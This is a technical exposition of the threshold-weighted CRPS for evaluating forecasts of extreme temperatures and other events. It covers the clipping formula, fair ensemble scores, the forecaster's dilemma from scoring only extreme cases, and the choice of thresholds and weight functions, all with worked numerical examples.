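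With a weight of 1 only between two limits, the twCRPS depends on how the forecast divides the remaining probability between the two sides, as well as on the forecast inside the band. Suppose the limits are 40 and 42 °C and the 39 °C member of the running ensemble is moved to 43 °C. Both versions have exactly one member inside the band, at 41 °C, but on a 37 °C day the original scores 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20 and the altered one 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. The score is still proper, and an evaluator may want this sensitivity, since the two forecasts give different probabilities that the temperature will pass 40 °C. *Localizing strictly proper scoring rules* supplies an alternative for evaluators who don't.

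Van Velthoven and colleagues deal with the ties by reporting the ordinary CRPS alongside the tail score. A small positive weight below t would also restore strict properness, but the score would then depend partly on the forecast distribution below t.

### The same score by clipping

The twCRPS has a second formula, which is easier to compute and shows what the weight does to a forecast. The distance between two numbers a and b is the length of the stretch of thresholds that separates them, so

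|a − b| = ∫ (1{a ≤ z} − 1{b ≤ z})² dz

Let X and X′ be two independent draws from F, and write h for 1{y ≤ z}. At a fixed threshold, averaging over the draws gives

E(1{X ≤ z} − h)² = F(z) − 2F(z)h + h

½E(1{X ≤ z} − 1{X′ ≤ z})² = F(z) − F(z)²

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves F(z)² − 2F(z)h + h. Because h is 0 or 1, it equals its own square, and the expression is (F(z) − h)², the Brier score at z. Integrating over z gives

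CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

The first term is the average distance between a draw from the forecast and the outcome. The second term subtracts half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast. Without it, a forecaster would do best to report a single value.

To include a weight, measure distance on a rescaled axis, on which a stretch of thresholds counts for as much as the weight it carries. Let v be an antiderivative of w, meaning that v(b) − v(a) is the integral of w from a to b. The same steps then give

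twCRPS(F, y) = E|v(X) − v(y)| − ½E|v(X) − v(X′)|

Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel proved this for general weights and call v the chaining function. They describe the twCRPS as a kernel score, which compares forecasts and outcomes using a measure of the distance between pairs of values.

For a weight of 1 above t and 0 below, one antiderivative is v(z) = max(z, t), which replaces every value below t with t and leaves higher values unchanged. The twCRPS is therefore the ordinary CRPS computed after applying v to both the forecast and the outcome. For cold extremes, the evaluator uses min(z, t) instead.

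Clipping turns the ensemble in the running example into 40, 40, 40, 41 and 43 °C and leaves an outcome of 42 °C unchanged. The members' distances from the outcome are 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1 °C, with a mean of 1.6 °C. The distances between members add up to 28 °C over the 25 ordered pairs, so half their mean is 28/50 = 0.56 °C. The score is 1.6 − 0.56 = 1.04 °C, as in the table.

An outcome of 37 °C is treated as 40 °C. The distances are then 0, 0, 0, 1 and 3, with a mean of 0.8, so the score is 0.8 − 0.56 = 0.24 °C. Every outcome at or below 40 °C gives the same score. It is the penalty for placing some probability above the threshold when the outcome did not exceed it.

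Clipping moves the three lower members to 40 °C, where they keep their 60% of the probability, so the tail is not rescaled. If the evaluator dropped them and treated 41 and 43 °C as the whole forecast, forecasts with high and low probabilities of exceeding 40 °C would look the same whenever they had the same conditional distribution above that threshold.

*Weighted scoringRules* (Allen, 2023), a paper on an extension of the R package scoringRules, gives a small example in which the twCRPS does not depend on how far an outcome falls below the threshold. The forecast was a standard normal distribution, represented by 10,000 random draws for each outcome, and the threshold was 0. Three of the five outcomes fell below it. Their ordinary CRPS values were 0.275, 1.230 and 0.246, but their twCRPS values were 0.120, 0.115 and 0.119. The exact twCRPS for this forecast is 0.117 for any outcome below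 0, and the small differences come from the random draws.

### Severity as well as occurrence

The Brier score at 40 °C cannot tell the running ensemble from one whose hottest member is 47 °C instead of 43 °C. The twCRPS can:

| Outcome (°C) | Brier score at 40 °C, either ensemble | twCRPS, hottest member 43 °C | twCRPS, hottest member 47 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 42 | 0.36 | 1.04 | 1.20 |
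| 49 | 0.36 | 7.64 | 6.20 |

The hotter member, at 47 °C, raises the integrated score by 0.16 °C on a 37 °C or a 42 °C day and lowers it by 1.44 °C on a 49 °C day. If these were the only possible outcomes, it would lower the average score once the chance of 49 °C exceeded 10%. The same 10% cutoff applies to the Brier score at each threshold from 43 to 47 °C, because one ensemble forecasts 0.2 there and the other 0, and 0.1 is halfway between them.

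The cost-loss argument for the Brier score extends to the twCRPS. Users differ in the temperature at which damage begins as well as in what protection costs them, so one railway may have to act at 40 °C and another at 42 °C. Among users with the same threshold and evenly spread cost-loss ratios, the total regret is half the Brier score at that threshold. If thresholds are also spread evenly over all values above t, the total regret is half the twCRPS above t.

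Adding up the scores across thresholds hides where a forecast went wrong. Suppose another ensemble has members at 38, 39, 40.5, 40.5 and 40.5 °C before the 42 °C day. It gives a 0.6 probability of exceeding 40 °C, so its Brier score there is 0.16, better than the running ensemble's 0.36. Its twCRPS is 1.58 °C, worse than 1.04 °C, because none of its members is above 40.5 °C. It was better at predicting that the temperature would pass 40 °C but worse at predicting by how much. Gneiting and Ranjan recommend plotting the penalty at each threshold to show such differences.

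### Moving the threshold

With a weight of 1 above t, the twCRPS is the area under the Brier score curve to the right of t. Raising t slightly removes a thin strip whose height is the Brier score at t. The Brier score is thus minus the slope of the twCRPS as a function of t:

d/dt twCRPS = −BS(t)

The Brier score jumps at the ensemble members and at the outcome, so the curve has a corner at each of these points. On the 42 °C day, the running ensemble's twCRPS is 1.40 °C for t = 39 °C, 1.04 for 40, 0.68 for 41, 0.04 for 42 and 0 for 43. It falls by 0.36 per degree up to 41 °C and by 0.64 over the next degree, matching the Brier scores in the table.

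The Brier score is never negative, so the twCRPS cannot increase as t increases. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore warn that a lower value at a more extreme threshold does not mean the forecast is better. In the example, the forecast and the outcome stayed the same and only the range of thresholds shrank. For the same reason, if two stations have different thresholds, a mean twCRPS of 0.05 °C at one and 0.02 °C at the other does not by itself show which station has the better forecasts. Methods have to be compared at the same t and on the same cases.

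Allen suggests plotting each method's mean twCRPS against the threshold t. As t decreases, each curve approaches that method's mean CRPS. The method with the lower curve at t has the better tail score, and the method whose curve falls faster at t has the higher Brier score there. A method can therefore have the lower curve at 40 °C and still be worse at forecasting whether the temperature will exceed 40 °C.

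### Computing the score

For some predictive distributions the integral has an exact formula. If F is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and ω = (y − μ)/σ, then

CRPS = σ[ω(2Φ(ω) − 1) + 2φ(ω) − 1/√π]

where Φ and φ are the distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. For the twCRPS above t one also needs the function

J(a) = aΦ(a)² + 2φ(a)Φ(a) − Φ(a√2)/√π

which is the integral of Φ² up to a. If the outcome is at or below t, the twCRPS is σJ((μ − t)/σ). If it is above t, the twCRPS is the CRPS minus σJ((t − μ)/σ), the part that comes from thresholds below t.

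The normal forecast from Van Velthoven and colleagues has a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. With t = 40 °C and an outcome of 43 °C, its CRPS and twCRPS are both about 1.45 °C, because very little of the penalty comes from below the threshold. For an outcome of 38 °C, the CRPS is 2.44 °C and the twCRPS is 0.60 °C.

Exact formulas for arbitrary weights are hard to find, so the extension that Allen describes uses samples. To score smooth predictive distributions for rainfall in Innsbruck, Allen drew 1,000 values from each and applied v to the draws and the outcome before computing the ordinary CRPS. A user who starts from a weight has to integrate it first to get v, which is easy for the usual choices. For example, if the weight is 1 between a and b and 0 elsewhere, v replaces values below a by a and values above b by b.

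One can also approximate the twCRPS by summing Brier scores over a grid of thresholds, each multiplied by the weight and the grid spacing. With thresholds of 40, 41 and 42 °C, the sum for the 42 °C day is 0.36 + 0.64 + 0.04 = 1.04 °C, which is exact because the members and the outcome are whole degrees. With thresholds at only 40 and 42 °C, it is (0.36 + 0.04) × 2 = 0.80 °C. This is a poor approximation, but the sum is still a proper score if the evaluator fixes the grid beforehand, because it is also a non-negative mixture of Brier scores. Stopping the grid too early causes a larger error. If it ends at 45 °C, the example ensemble's penalty for a 49 °C day is 3.64 °C instead of 7.64 °C.

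For an ensemble with members x₁ to x_M, the clipping formula is exact and needs no grid:

twCRPS = (1/M) Σ |v(xᵢ) − v(y)| − (1/(2M²)) Σ Σ |v(xᵢ) − v(xⱼ)|

The double sum runs over all pairs of members, and its cost grows with the square of the ensemble size. A 50-member ensemble has 1,225 distinct pairs, which adds up over millions of cases. The developers of scoringrules, a Python package, list cheaper equivalents in *Ensemble forecasts*, a page of its documentation. One of them sorts the members first and then needs a single pass. With the clipped members in increasing order and c for the clipped outcome, it is

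(2/M) Σ [1{c ≤ xᵢ} − (2i − 1)/(2M)] (xᵢ − c)

For the 42 °C day, the five terms of the sum are 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 0.7 and 0.1. They add up to 2.6, and multiplying by 2/5 gives 1.04 again.

The twCRPS stays finite when no ensemble member is above t, whereas the logarithmic score can be infinite. Such an ensemble has a twCRPS of 0 if the outcome also stays below t, and otherwise its twCRPS is the amount by which the outcome exceeds t.

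### Ensemble size and fair scores

These formulas take the ensemble's staircase to be the forecast. Forecasters more often think of the members as a random sample from some underlying distribution, and then the scores have a bias. Suppose each of M independent members exceeds the threshold with probability p, while the true probability is π. The expected Brier score of the ensemble is

(p − π)² + π(1 − π) + p(1 − p)/M

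The last term is the amount that sampling noise adds to the expected score. It is zero when p is 0 or 1, so a forecaster can lower the expected score by making the ensemble overconfident. For an event with a true probability of 0.25, the expected score is lowest when p is 0 for an ensemble of two members, 0.17 for four and 0.21 for eight (Ferro, 2014, *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*).

The problem is worse for rare events. Minimizing the expression above shows that if an event has a probability of 1/(2M) or less, the best ensemble never forecasts it. With 50 members the limit is 1%, a case that ECMWF's *Ensemble verification and extreme events* singles out. The CRPS has the same bias. Ferro finds that when the outcome is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the best two-member ensemble has a standard deviation of only 0.38, and the best eight-member ensemble has 0.79.

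Ferro calls a score for ensembles fair if its expected value is lowest when the members come from the same distribution as the outcome. The fair Brier score subtracts an unbiased estimate of the noise term:

fair BS = BS − p(1 − p)/(M − 1)

where p is now the share of members above the threshold. For the running example on the 42 °C day this is 0.36 − 0.24/4 = 0.30.

The correction holds at every threshold, so integrating it gives a fair twCRPS. It removes 0.06 between 40 and 41 °C and 0.04 per degree over the next two degrees, which lowers the score by 0.14, from 1.04 to 0.90 °C. The clipping formula changes only in the denominator of the double sum, where M(M − 1) replaces M². The second term becomes 28/40 = 0.70, and the score is again 1.6 − 0.70 = 0.90 °C. On the 37 °C day, the fair Brier score and the fair twCRPS are both 0.10.

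The correction matters most when the competing ensembles differ in size. If an ensemble's M members come from the right distribution, its expected uncorrected score is 1 + 1/M times the distribution's own score. The excess is 20% for five members, about 3% for 32 and 1.6% for 64. Van Velthoven and colleagues, whose ensembles differed in size, used fair scores throughout. When the sizes are similar, the correction may change little. In two seasonal rainfall forecasts that Ferro examined, it lowered the CRPS from 51 to 49 mm a month for ECMWF and from 42 to 39 for Météo-France, which still scored better.

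Fair scores do not suit every purpose. The scoringrules package uses the uncorrected version by default. Its developers point out that people who act on an ensemble usually have only its members, not the distribution behind them. An evaluator who wants to know how good those 50 members were as a forecast should keep the penalty for a small ensemble.

Fairness also depends on the members being random draws. Suppose a forecaster has five members below 40 °C and changes one of them to 45 °C by hand. If the day stays below 40 °C, the fair twCRPS is 0 either way. If it reaches 42 °C, the change lowers the penalty from 2 to 1.2 °C. A forecaster who can choose the members can therefore include one extreme value in every forecast without being penalized on days that stay below 40 °C. The uncorrected twCRPS gives the same false alarm a penalty of 0.2 °C.

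Members that depend on one another need a different correction. Ferro gives a fair version of the Brier score for ensembles in which every pair of members has the same known correlation, but for some other forms of dependence no useful fair score exists. Weather centres rarely state how their members depend on one another, and Ferro shows that estimating the correlation from the ensemble would make the score unfair again. Ferro recommends evaluating the ensemble under the assumption that matches how people will use it, which often means treating it as a random sample.

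## Why scoring only the extreme cases fails

An evaluator who cares about heat may find it simpler to average the ordinary score over only the days when the temperature passed the threshold than to use the twCRPS. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017) named the resulting problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. If evaluators look only at cases that turned out extreme, forecasters have to choose between reporting what they believe and getting a good score.

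The Brier score shows the problem most clearly. On days when the threshold is exceeded, the outcome is coded 1, so the penalty for a forecast probability p is (1 − p)². If only those days are scored, a forecaster who says 100% every day gets a perfect score of zero, even if the threshold is exceeded on only one day in 600 and the forecast is wrong on the other 599.

The CRPS has the same weakness. Take a forecaster who believes the five-member distribution, in which 36, 38, 39, 41 and 43 °C are equally likely, and who considers reporting only the two hot members. If the belief is right, the expected scores are:

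| Report | CRPS, all days | CRPS, exceedance days only | twCRPS above 40 °C, all days | twCRPS above 40 °C, exceedance days only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five members (honest) | 1.36 | 1.64 | 0.56 | 1.04 |
| Only 41 and 43 °C | 2.50 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.50 |

Under both scores, the honest report does better over all days but worse over the exceedance days alone. A tail score therefore still penalizes honest reporting if the evaluator discards the other days.

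### The outcome-weighting theorem

Gneiting and Ranjan proved that this happens with any proper score. Let S₀ be a proper score, let g be the density the forecaster believes in, and let w(y) be a non-negative weight that depends on the outcome. The evaluator multiplies each penalty by the weight, so the score is w(y)S₀(f, y) for a reported density f. The theorem says that the expected value of this score is lowest for the report

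g_w(y) = w(y)g(y)/c, where c = ∫ w(y)g(y) dy

This is the believed density multiplied by the weight and rescaled so that it integrates to 1.

The proof rewrites the expected score:

E_g[w(Y)S₀(f, Y)] = ∫ w(y)g(y)S₀(f, y) dy = c ∫ g_w(y)S₀(f, y) dy

As long as the constant c is positive and finite, it does not affect which report is best, because it does not depend on the report. The last integral is the expected value of S₀ for a forecaster who believes g_w. Since S₀ is proper, reporting g_w minimizes it. If S₀ is strictly proper, no other report does as well, so honesty is optimal only when g_w = g, which requires the weight to be constant wherever g puts any probability. The incentive to misreport comes from the propriety of S₀, which now rewards the forecaster for matching g_w instead of g. Allen and colleagues state the result for distributions in general, so it also covers ensembles,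 which have no density.

Averaging over exceedance days is the special case where the weight is 1 above t and 0 below, except that the evaluator divides by the number of exceedances instead of the number of cases. As Lerch and colleagues point out, this changes every method's mean by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ranking. With this weight, g_w is the forecaster's distribution given that the threshold will be passed, which in the example is 41 or 43 °C with equal probability.

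Milder weights also fail. Suppose the evaluator keeps every day but counts the penalty ten times if the temperature exceeds the threshold. A forecaster who believes the probability is π then minimizes the expected Brier score by reporting

p = 10π/(10π + 1 − π)

A belief of 10% becomes a report of 53%, and a belief of 2% becomes 17%.

The twCRPS also has a weight, but it depends on the threshold z rather than the outcome y. Each threshold's Brier score gets the same weight whether the day reaches 37 °C or 42 °C, so the twCRPS still penalizes false alarms. Multiplying the score by w(y) reduces or removes that penalty, because the weight then depends on the observed temperature.

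### Exaggeration towards the centre

The theorem implies that forecasters will overstate the probability of whatever region the weight favours, which need not be the extremes. In economics it has sometimes been the middle of the distribution. In 2007 the economists Gianni Amisano and Raffaella Giacomini proposed a test that compares logarithmic scores weighted by the outcome. Gneiting and Ranjan showed that forecasters can do better on this test by misreporting their beliefs.

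For example, suppose the outcome is standard normal and the weight is the standard normal density, which is highest at 0. The product of the two densities is proportional to exp(−y²), so by the theorem the best report is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/2. Its expected weighted logarithmic score is 0.303, against 0.330 for the true distribution (lower is better), although its unweighted score is worse (1.57 against 1.42). If the same normal density weights the thresholds of a twCRPS, the true distribution scores better (0.167 against 0.170).

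### Three forecasters

The best-known demonstration is a simulation by Lerch and colleagues. In each of 10,000 cases a mean μ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/3, and the outcome Y then comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 2/3. Over all cases Y is standard normal. Three forecasters compete:

- The perfect forecaster knows μ and reports the correct distribution, with mean μ and variance 2/3.
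- The unconditional forecaster ignores μ and always reports the standard normal distribution, which is climatology in this artificial world.
- The extremist knows μ but adds 2.5 to it every time.

An extreme event is an outcome above 1.64, the 95th percentile, so about 500 of the 10,000 cases qualify. The mean scores were:

| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, outcomes above 1.64 only | twCRPS above 1.64, all cases |
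|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist has by far the worst CRPS but the best restricted CRPS. Its logarithmic score is also much worse than the perfect forecaster's over all cases (5.90 versus 1.22) but better on the restricted cases (1.88 versus 2.30).

The perfect forecaster does badly on the selected cases because selection favours outcomes that were higher than could be expected beforehand. Among cases where Y is 2, the perfect forecaster's mean is 0.67 on average, which is 1.33 too low, while the extremist's is 3.17, which is 1.17 too high and so slightly closer. The perfect forecast is still correct, because an outcome of 2 usually needs both a high μ and a large chance deviation, and only μ was known beforehand.

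The twCRPS again ranks the extremist, who exaggerates by 2.5, last by a wide margin. But the gap between the perfect and the unconditional forecaster is only 0.001, or about 5% of the score, compared with about 19% for the ordinary CRPS. Knowing μ helps less in the tail than over the whole range. If μ is one standard deviation above its average, the probability of exceeding 1.64 rises only from 5% to about 10%, so most of the uncertainty about extreme outcomes remains. An evaluator with a few hundred cases could therefore easily rank the perfect forecaster below the unconditional one, who knows only the climatology.

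### When the effect is strong

Lerch and colleagues also varied the share of the outcome's variance that the forecaster cannot predict, which was 2/3 above. The extremist loses even on the restricted cases when this share is small, but wins on them when it is large enough. They conclude that the dilemma arises in systems with moderate to weak predictability, and name macroeconomic and earthquake forecasting as likely examples.

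This holds for that extremist, who adds a very large 2.5 to the forecast. Smaller exaggerations improve the restricted score even when predictability is good. Outcomes above 1.64 average 2.06, and the perfect forecaster's mean falls short of them on average by 2.06 times the unpredictable share. Under squared error, adding any positive constant less than twice this shortfall improves the restricted score. With an unpredictable share of 2/3, the shortfall is 1.38 and the limit is 2.75, so adding 2.5 still improves the score. With a share of 0.1, the limit is 0.41, so adding 2.5 would worsen the score but adding 0.2 would improve it. The limit shrinks as predictability improves and reaches zero only when the forecast is certain.

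Scoring only the extreme cases can also favour an exaggerated forecast when nobody intended to exaggerate. Suppose a model produces a single value X that has a correlation of 0.8 with the outcome, and both are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The best forecast of the mean is 0.8X, which has a mean squared error of 0.36, compared with 0.40 for X itself. But on outcomes above 1.64, X has the lower error, 0.54 against 0.80, even though the two forecasts contain the same information. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about weather models in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*. They say that judging on observed records favours a single run of a physical model over a machine-learning model trained on squared error, because that training makes the model estimate the mean.

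Real forecasts can change places too. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models for US inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. The baseline predicted inflation from its own past values and assumed constant volatility, while a more flexible version let its parameters and volatility change over time. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the results were:

| Model | CRPS, all quarters | CRPS, high-inflation quarters only | twCRPS, high inflation |
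|---|---|---|---|
| Constant volatility | 0.167 | 0.214 | 0.026 |
| Changing volatility | 0.143 | 0.236 | 0.018 |

The high-inflation quarters were about a tenth of the sample, so the reversal is based on roughly ten observations. The baseline generally had wider prediction intervals, which probably helped it in those quarters. Strangely, all four models also scored better on these quarters when forecasting four quarters ahead than one quarter ahead. Forecasters presumably don't lose information as the date approaches, so this result reflects how the quarters were chosen more than how well the models forecast.

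### The days that mattered

The natural objection is that users care about the dangerous days. A flood agency that failed to forecast the decade's one serious flood can't excuse itself by pointing to thousands of correctly forecast dry days.

But the days without an exceedance have costs as well. The rail operator in the earlier example pays £20,000 to slow the trains and loses £100,000 if they run at full speed above the threshold. If the station passes the threshold on 2% of days, an operator who never slows the trains loses £2,000 a day on average. An operator who follows a forecaster who always says 100% pays £20,000 every day, ten times as much. The restricted method still gives that forecaster a perfect score because it leaves out the 98% of days without an exceedance.

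Public discussion tends to use the restricted score anyway. Lerch and colleagues collected headlines about economists who had foreseen the financial crisis and weather services that had missed a storm. They also cite Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang's study of the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters, which found that those who did best on the extreme cases tended to do worse overall. This would be expected if some forecasters routinely make bold predictions and are occasionally right.

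Examining forecasts for extreme days can still be useful. Case studies can show how a forecast failed, although Loveday and Hertneky (2025), in *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts*, warn that they may be prone to selection bias and may not generalize. Conditional averages can also describe performance if they are clearly labelled as conditional. *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting* (2026) reports scores on 120 observed extremes and states that they show how the forecasts behaved given that an extreme occurred, not whether the system can identify rare events in general. Such averages become a problem when evaluators use them to rank methods. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, name recent comparisons of weather models that did so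 and note that the practice favours whichever method predicts extremes more often.

These averages are easy to misread even as descriptions. *Vernier* (2026), a paper on a model of local surface weather, sorts cases by the observed value and finds that the model underestimates strong winds and hot conditions and overestimates cold ones. An ideal forecast would show the same pattern, as the perfect forecaster does when the outcome is 2. Separating real bias from the effect of selection requires knowing how large an ideal forecast's error would be in these cases, which is known only in simulations. For its comparisons, *Vernier* instead uses the twCRPS over all cases.

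Conditioning on the outcome has one established use, which is to measure discrimination, or how much forecasts differ between days with and without the event. The hit rate, for example, is the share of exceedances that a warning preceded. *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) defends sorting cases by observation for this purpose, and tests how well forecasts separate heavy rain from moderate rain using only cases that turned out fairly wet. The test assumes that users can identify the wet areas in advance. Where they can't, it leaves out the false alarms on dry days.

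A constant warning has a hit rate of 100%, so evaluators use a ROC curve, which plots the hit rate against the share of non-exceedance days that also had a warning. The curve shows the constant warning's false alarms, but the extremist and the perfect forecaster have identical ROC curves, because adding 2.5 to every forecast leaves the order of the days unchanged. Discrimination is worth measuring, but evaluators also need to check whether the stated probabilities are right.

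### Sorting by the forecast instead

Grouping cases by forecast avoids the problem, because outcomes then match a calibrated forecast on average. In the simulation, outcomes average 1 over the cases where the perfect forecaster's mean is 1. They also average 1 over the cases where the extremist's mean is 3.5, which shows the extremist's bias of 2.5.

Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, uses supermarket sales to explain the difference between grouping by outcome and grouping by forecast. Suppose a shop has a calibrated forecast of each item's average daily sales, and every forecast is above zero. If the evaluator groups the items by actual sales, those that sold nothing will all look over-forecast, and the day's best sellers will tend to look under-forecast. Grouping by forecast shows no bias, because items forecast to sell five units do sell about five on average.

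The invented record of 100 summer days shows how scoring only the exceedance days can mislead someone who is trying to improve a forecast. The table compares the original ensemble with the version recalibrated to the observed frequencies:

| Forecast | Brier score, all 100 days | Brier score, 20 exceedance days | Mean probability on exceedance days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0, 0.4, 0.8) | 0.112 | 0.328 | 0.50 |
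| Recalibrated (0.05, 0.3, 0.8) | 0.1075 | 0.372 | 0.46 |

The correction improves the score over the whole summer but worsens it on the exceedance days. An evaluator who looked only at those days would reject the correction and would probably ask for higher probabilities, even though the 0.4 forecasts were already too high.

Lerch and colleagues call sorting by the forecast unproblematic, which is true for checking calibration. Ranking forecasters on a subset of days needs more care if the subset depends on their own forecasts. If an evaluator scores a forecaster only on days when that forecaster gave at least 50%, someone who believes 60% can report 49% and avoid an expected Brier penalty of 0.24. To compare forecasters on threatening days, evaluators can choose the days using a forecast that none of them controls.

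## Choosing the thresholds and the weight function

The choice of weight function determines which users' decisions count in the evaluation. By the cost-loss argument, if w(z) is the number of users for whom damage begins at temperature z, and their cost-loss ratios are evenly spread, their total regret is half the twCRPS. A weight of 1 above 40 °C and 0 below therefore describes a population in which damage begins at 49 °C for as many users as at 41 °C, and at 39 °C for no one. Loveday and Hertneky likewise base the choice of weight on the thresholds at which users make decisions.

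The evaluator has to choose the thresholds and weight function without looking at the outcomes being scored. If the evaluator set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the summer being evaluated, thresholds around 40 °C would count only in summers whose 99th percentile was below 40 °C. Those summers are milder, so the score would reward forecasts that run slightly cool. Taking the threshold from earlier years avoids this. Wessel and colleagues used data from 1979 to 2017 to set thresholds for forecasts of 2022, and Biegert and colleagues used 1979 to 2019 for forecasts of 2020. Trying many thresholds and reporting only the most flattering one also biases the comparison, even though the score is still proper.

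### Physical thresholds, quantiles and records

Four kinds of threshold are common, and they produce very different numbers of events:

| Threshold | What the evaluator learns | How often it is passed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, e.g. 25 °C everywhere | How well a method forecasts a level at which people act | Often at warm sites, perhaps never at cool ones |
| 99th percentile of each site's whole year | How well it forecasts each site's hottest days | 1% of past days, nearly all in the warm season |
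| 99th percentile for each site and month | How well it forecasts heat that is unusual for the time of year | 1% of past days in every month |
| Highest value on record for each site and month | How well it forecasts heat beyond past experience there | Very rarely, but more often as the climate warms |

A fixed threshold makes the most sense when it comes from evidence about harm. The Swiss weather service, MeteoSwiss, issues heat warnings when the daily mean temperature reaches 25 or 27 °C, levels it chose after a study of heat and health in Switzerland. Allen and colleagues used these levels to evaluate forecasts for 149 Swiss stations over seven summers. The mean reached 25 °C on at least one day in about 2.9% of three-day periods, but reached 27 °C on all three days in only 0.04%, about 60 of some 150,000. Several stations had no heat event at all, but they stayed in the evaluation because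 a method should also get credit for correctly forecasting no event.

Local quantiles spread the events evenly over the map, but they treat a harmless day at a cool site like a dangerous one at a hot site. Biegert and colleagues computed their quantiles over the whole year, so the chance of exceeding them varies with the season. Wessel and colleagues computed theirs separately for each month and time of day, so the events include winter warm spells as well as summer heatwaves. A hospital planning for heatstroke would prefer the whole-year quantiles, and a researcher studying how models handle unusual weather would probably prefer the monthly ones.

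A record is a less stable threshold than a quantile because it depends on a single past value. The chance of breaking it also changes with the climate. Biegert and colleagues compared 2020 with 41 earlier years. In an unchanging climate, each month would have a 1-in-42 chance of beating its record, and if months were independent, about a quarter of grid points would set at least one monthly record high during the year. The same would hold for record lows. In 2020, 34% of grid points set a record high for temperature and only 7% a record low, so the evaluation had 28,490 cases of record heat and 3,500 of record cold.

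### Shapes of weight function

The table gives four common shapes for the weight function, with their antiderivatives v. The last two columns give scores for the ensemble from the running example (36, 38, 39, 41 and 43 °C), with t = 40 °C, σ = 1 °C, warning levels at 40 and 42 °C that each count once, and tails below a = 10 °C and above b = 40 °C.

| Weight | w(z) | v(z) | 37 °C day | 42 °C day |
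|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator above t | 1{z > t} | max(z, t) | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| Normal distribution function centred at t | Φ((z − t)/σ) | (z − t)Φ((z − t)/σ) + σφ((z − t)/σ) | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Warning levels t₁, t₂, … | a lump of weight aₖ at each tₖ | sum of aₖ over the levels below z | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Both tails | 1{z < a} + 1{z > b} | min(z, a) + max(z, b) | 0.24 | 1.04 |

With the indicator weight, the score depends only on the accuracy of the forecast probabilities at thresholds above t. This sharp cutoff is awkward if nobody knows exactly where damage begins. If an evaluator represents that uncertainty by a normal distribution centered at t with standard deviation σ, averaging the indicator-weighted score over this distribution gives exactly the score in the second row.

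Allen points out that such a smooth weight is positive for every outcome. The score is therefore strictly proper, but in practice it barely separates the running ensemble from the absurd one with members at 5, 10, 15, 41 and 43 °C. On a 42 °C day the absurd ensemble scores 1.02 and the running ensemble 1.00. On a 37 °C day the absurd ensemble scores slightly better, with 0.25 against 0.27.

With warning levels, the weights aₖ set how much the Brier score at each level counts. Allen and colleagues, in their work on kernel scores, proved that the formula with v also holds in this case, where v is a step function that rises by aₖ at each level. The score evaluates only the forecast probability of exceeding each level. Moving the hottest member from 43 to 47 °C would leave it unchanged because no warning level lies between them. This suits a service whose users respond only to the colour of the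 warning.

The weight for both tails is for users who suffer at either end, such as a central bank that worries about inflation below 1% as well as above 3%. The score is simply the lower-tail score plus the upper-tail score, so the evaluator can report the two parts separately and should, because a method may be good at one and poor at the other. (In the table the cold part is zero, since neither the ensemble nor the outcome is anywhere near 10 °C.) A smooth version, which Allen and colleagues list in the Swiss paper, is

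w(z) = 1 − exp(−(z − μ)²/(2σ²)), with v(z) = z − σ√(2π)Φ((z − μ)/σ)

Here μ is the centre of the distribution. This weight emphasizes the tails only mildly, since it already reaches 39% of its maximum one standard deviation from the centre and 86% at two.

No weight function can make the score sensitive to every difference in the far tail. If two forecasts agree up to 45 °C and both give an exceedance probability of 0.001 there, their probabilities can differ by at most 0.001 at higher thresholds. With a weight of 1, the wrong forecast's expected score is therefore worse by at most a millionth of a degree for each degree above 45 °C. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of extremes using continuous ranked probability score distributions* (2019) shows more generally that a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can score almost as well as the true distribution under a weighted CRPS.

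### High thresholds and few events

Raising the threshold from 40 to 42 °C can change which forecast wins. Take the running ensemble and the rival from earlier with members at 38, 39, 40.5, 40.5 and 40.5 °C, and score both with the indicator weight:

| Outcome (°C) | Running, t = 40 | Rival, t = 40 | Running, t = 42 | Rival, t = 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 42 | 1.04 | 1.58 | 0.04 | 0 |
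| 44 | 2.64 | 3.58 | 1.64 | 2.00 |

On the 42 °C day, the running ensemble scores clearly better than its rival at t = 40 °C but worse at t = 42 °C. At the higher threshold, that day no longer counts as an exceedance, and the ensemble receives a small penalty for its member at 43 °C. Only a day above 42 °C would show that the rival had wrongly given such temperatures zero probability.

A high threshold targets the right events, but until they happen the score mostly measures how little probability each method gave them. Allen and colleagues compared Swiss temperature forecasts from a raw ensemble, a statistically corrected version of it and climatology over a range of thresholds. Climatology did much worse than the others overall but had the best score of the three at very high temperatures. The outcomes hardly ever reached such temperatures, and the raw ensemble tended to forecast them too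 often, as did the corrected one to a lesser degree.

A lower threshold brings in more events, but the score then mostly measures forecasts of less extreme ones. With the indicator weight, most of the score comes from thresholds just above t, because their outcomes are the least predictable. If the outcome is normally distributed and the forecast is its climatology, thresholds beyond the 99th percentile contribute about a sixth of the expected twCRPS when t is the 95th percentile. Moving t from the 99th percentile to the 95th to get five times as many events therefore mostly tests forecasts of moderately hot days. Applying the results to hotter days assumes that a method that is good at forecasting moderately hot days is also good at forecasting the rarer ones, and the scores at the higher threshold may be too noisy to check this.

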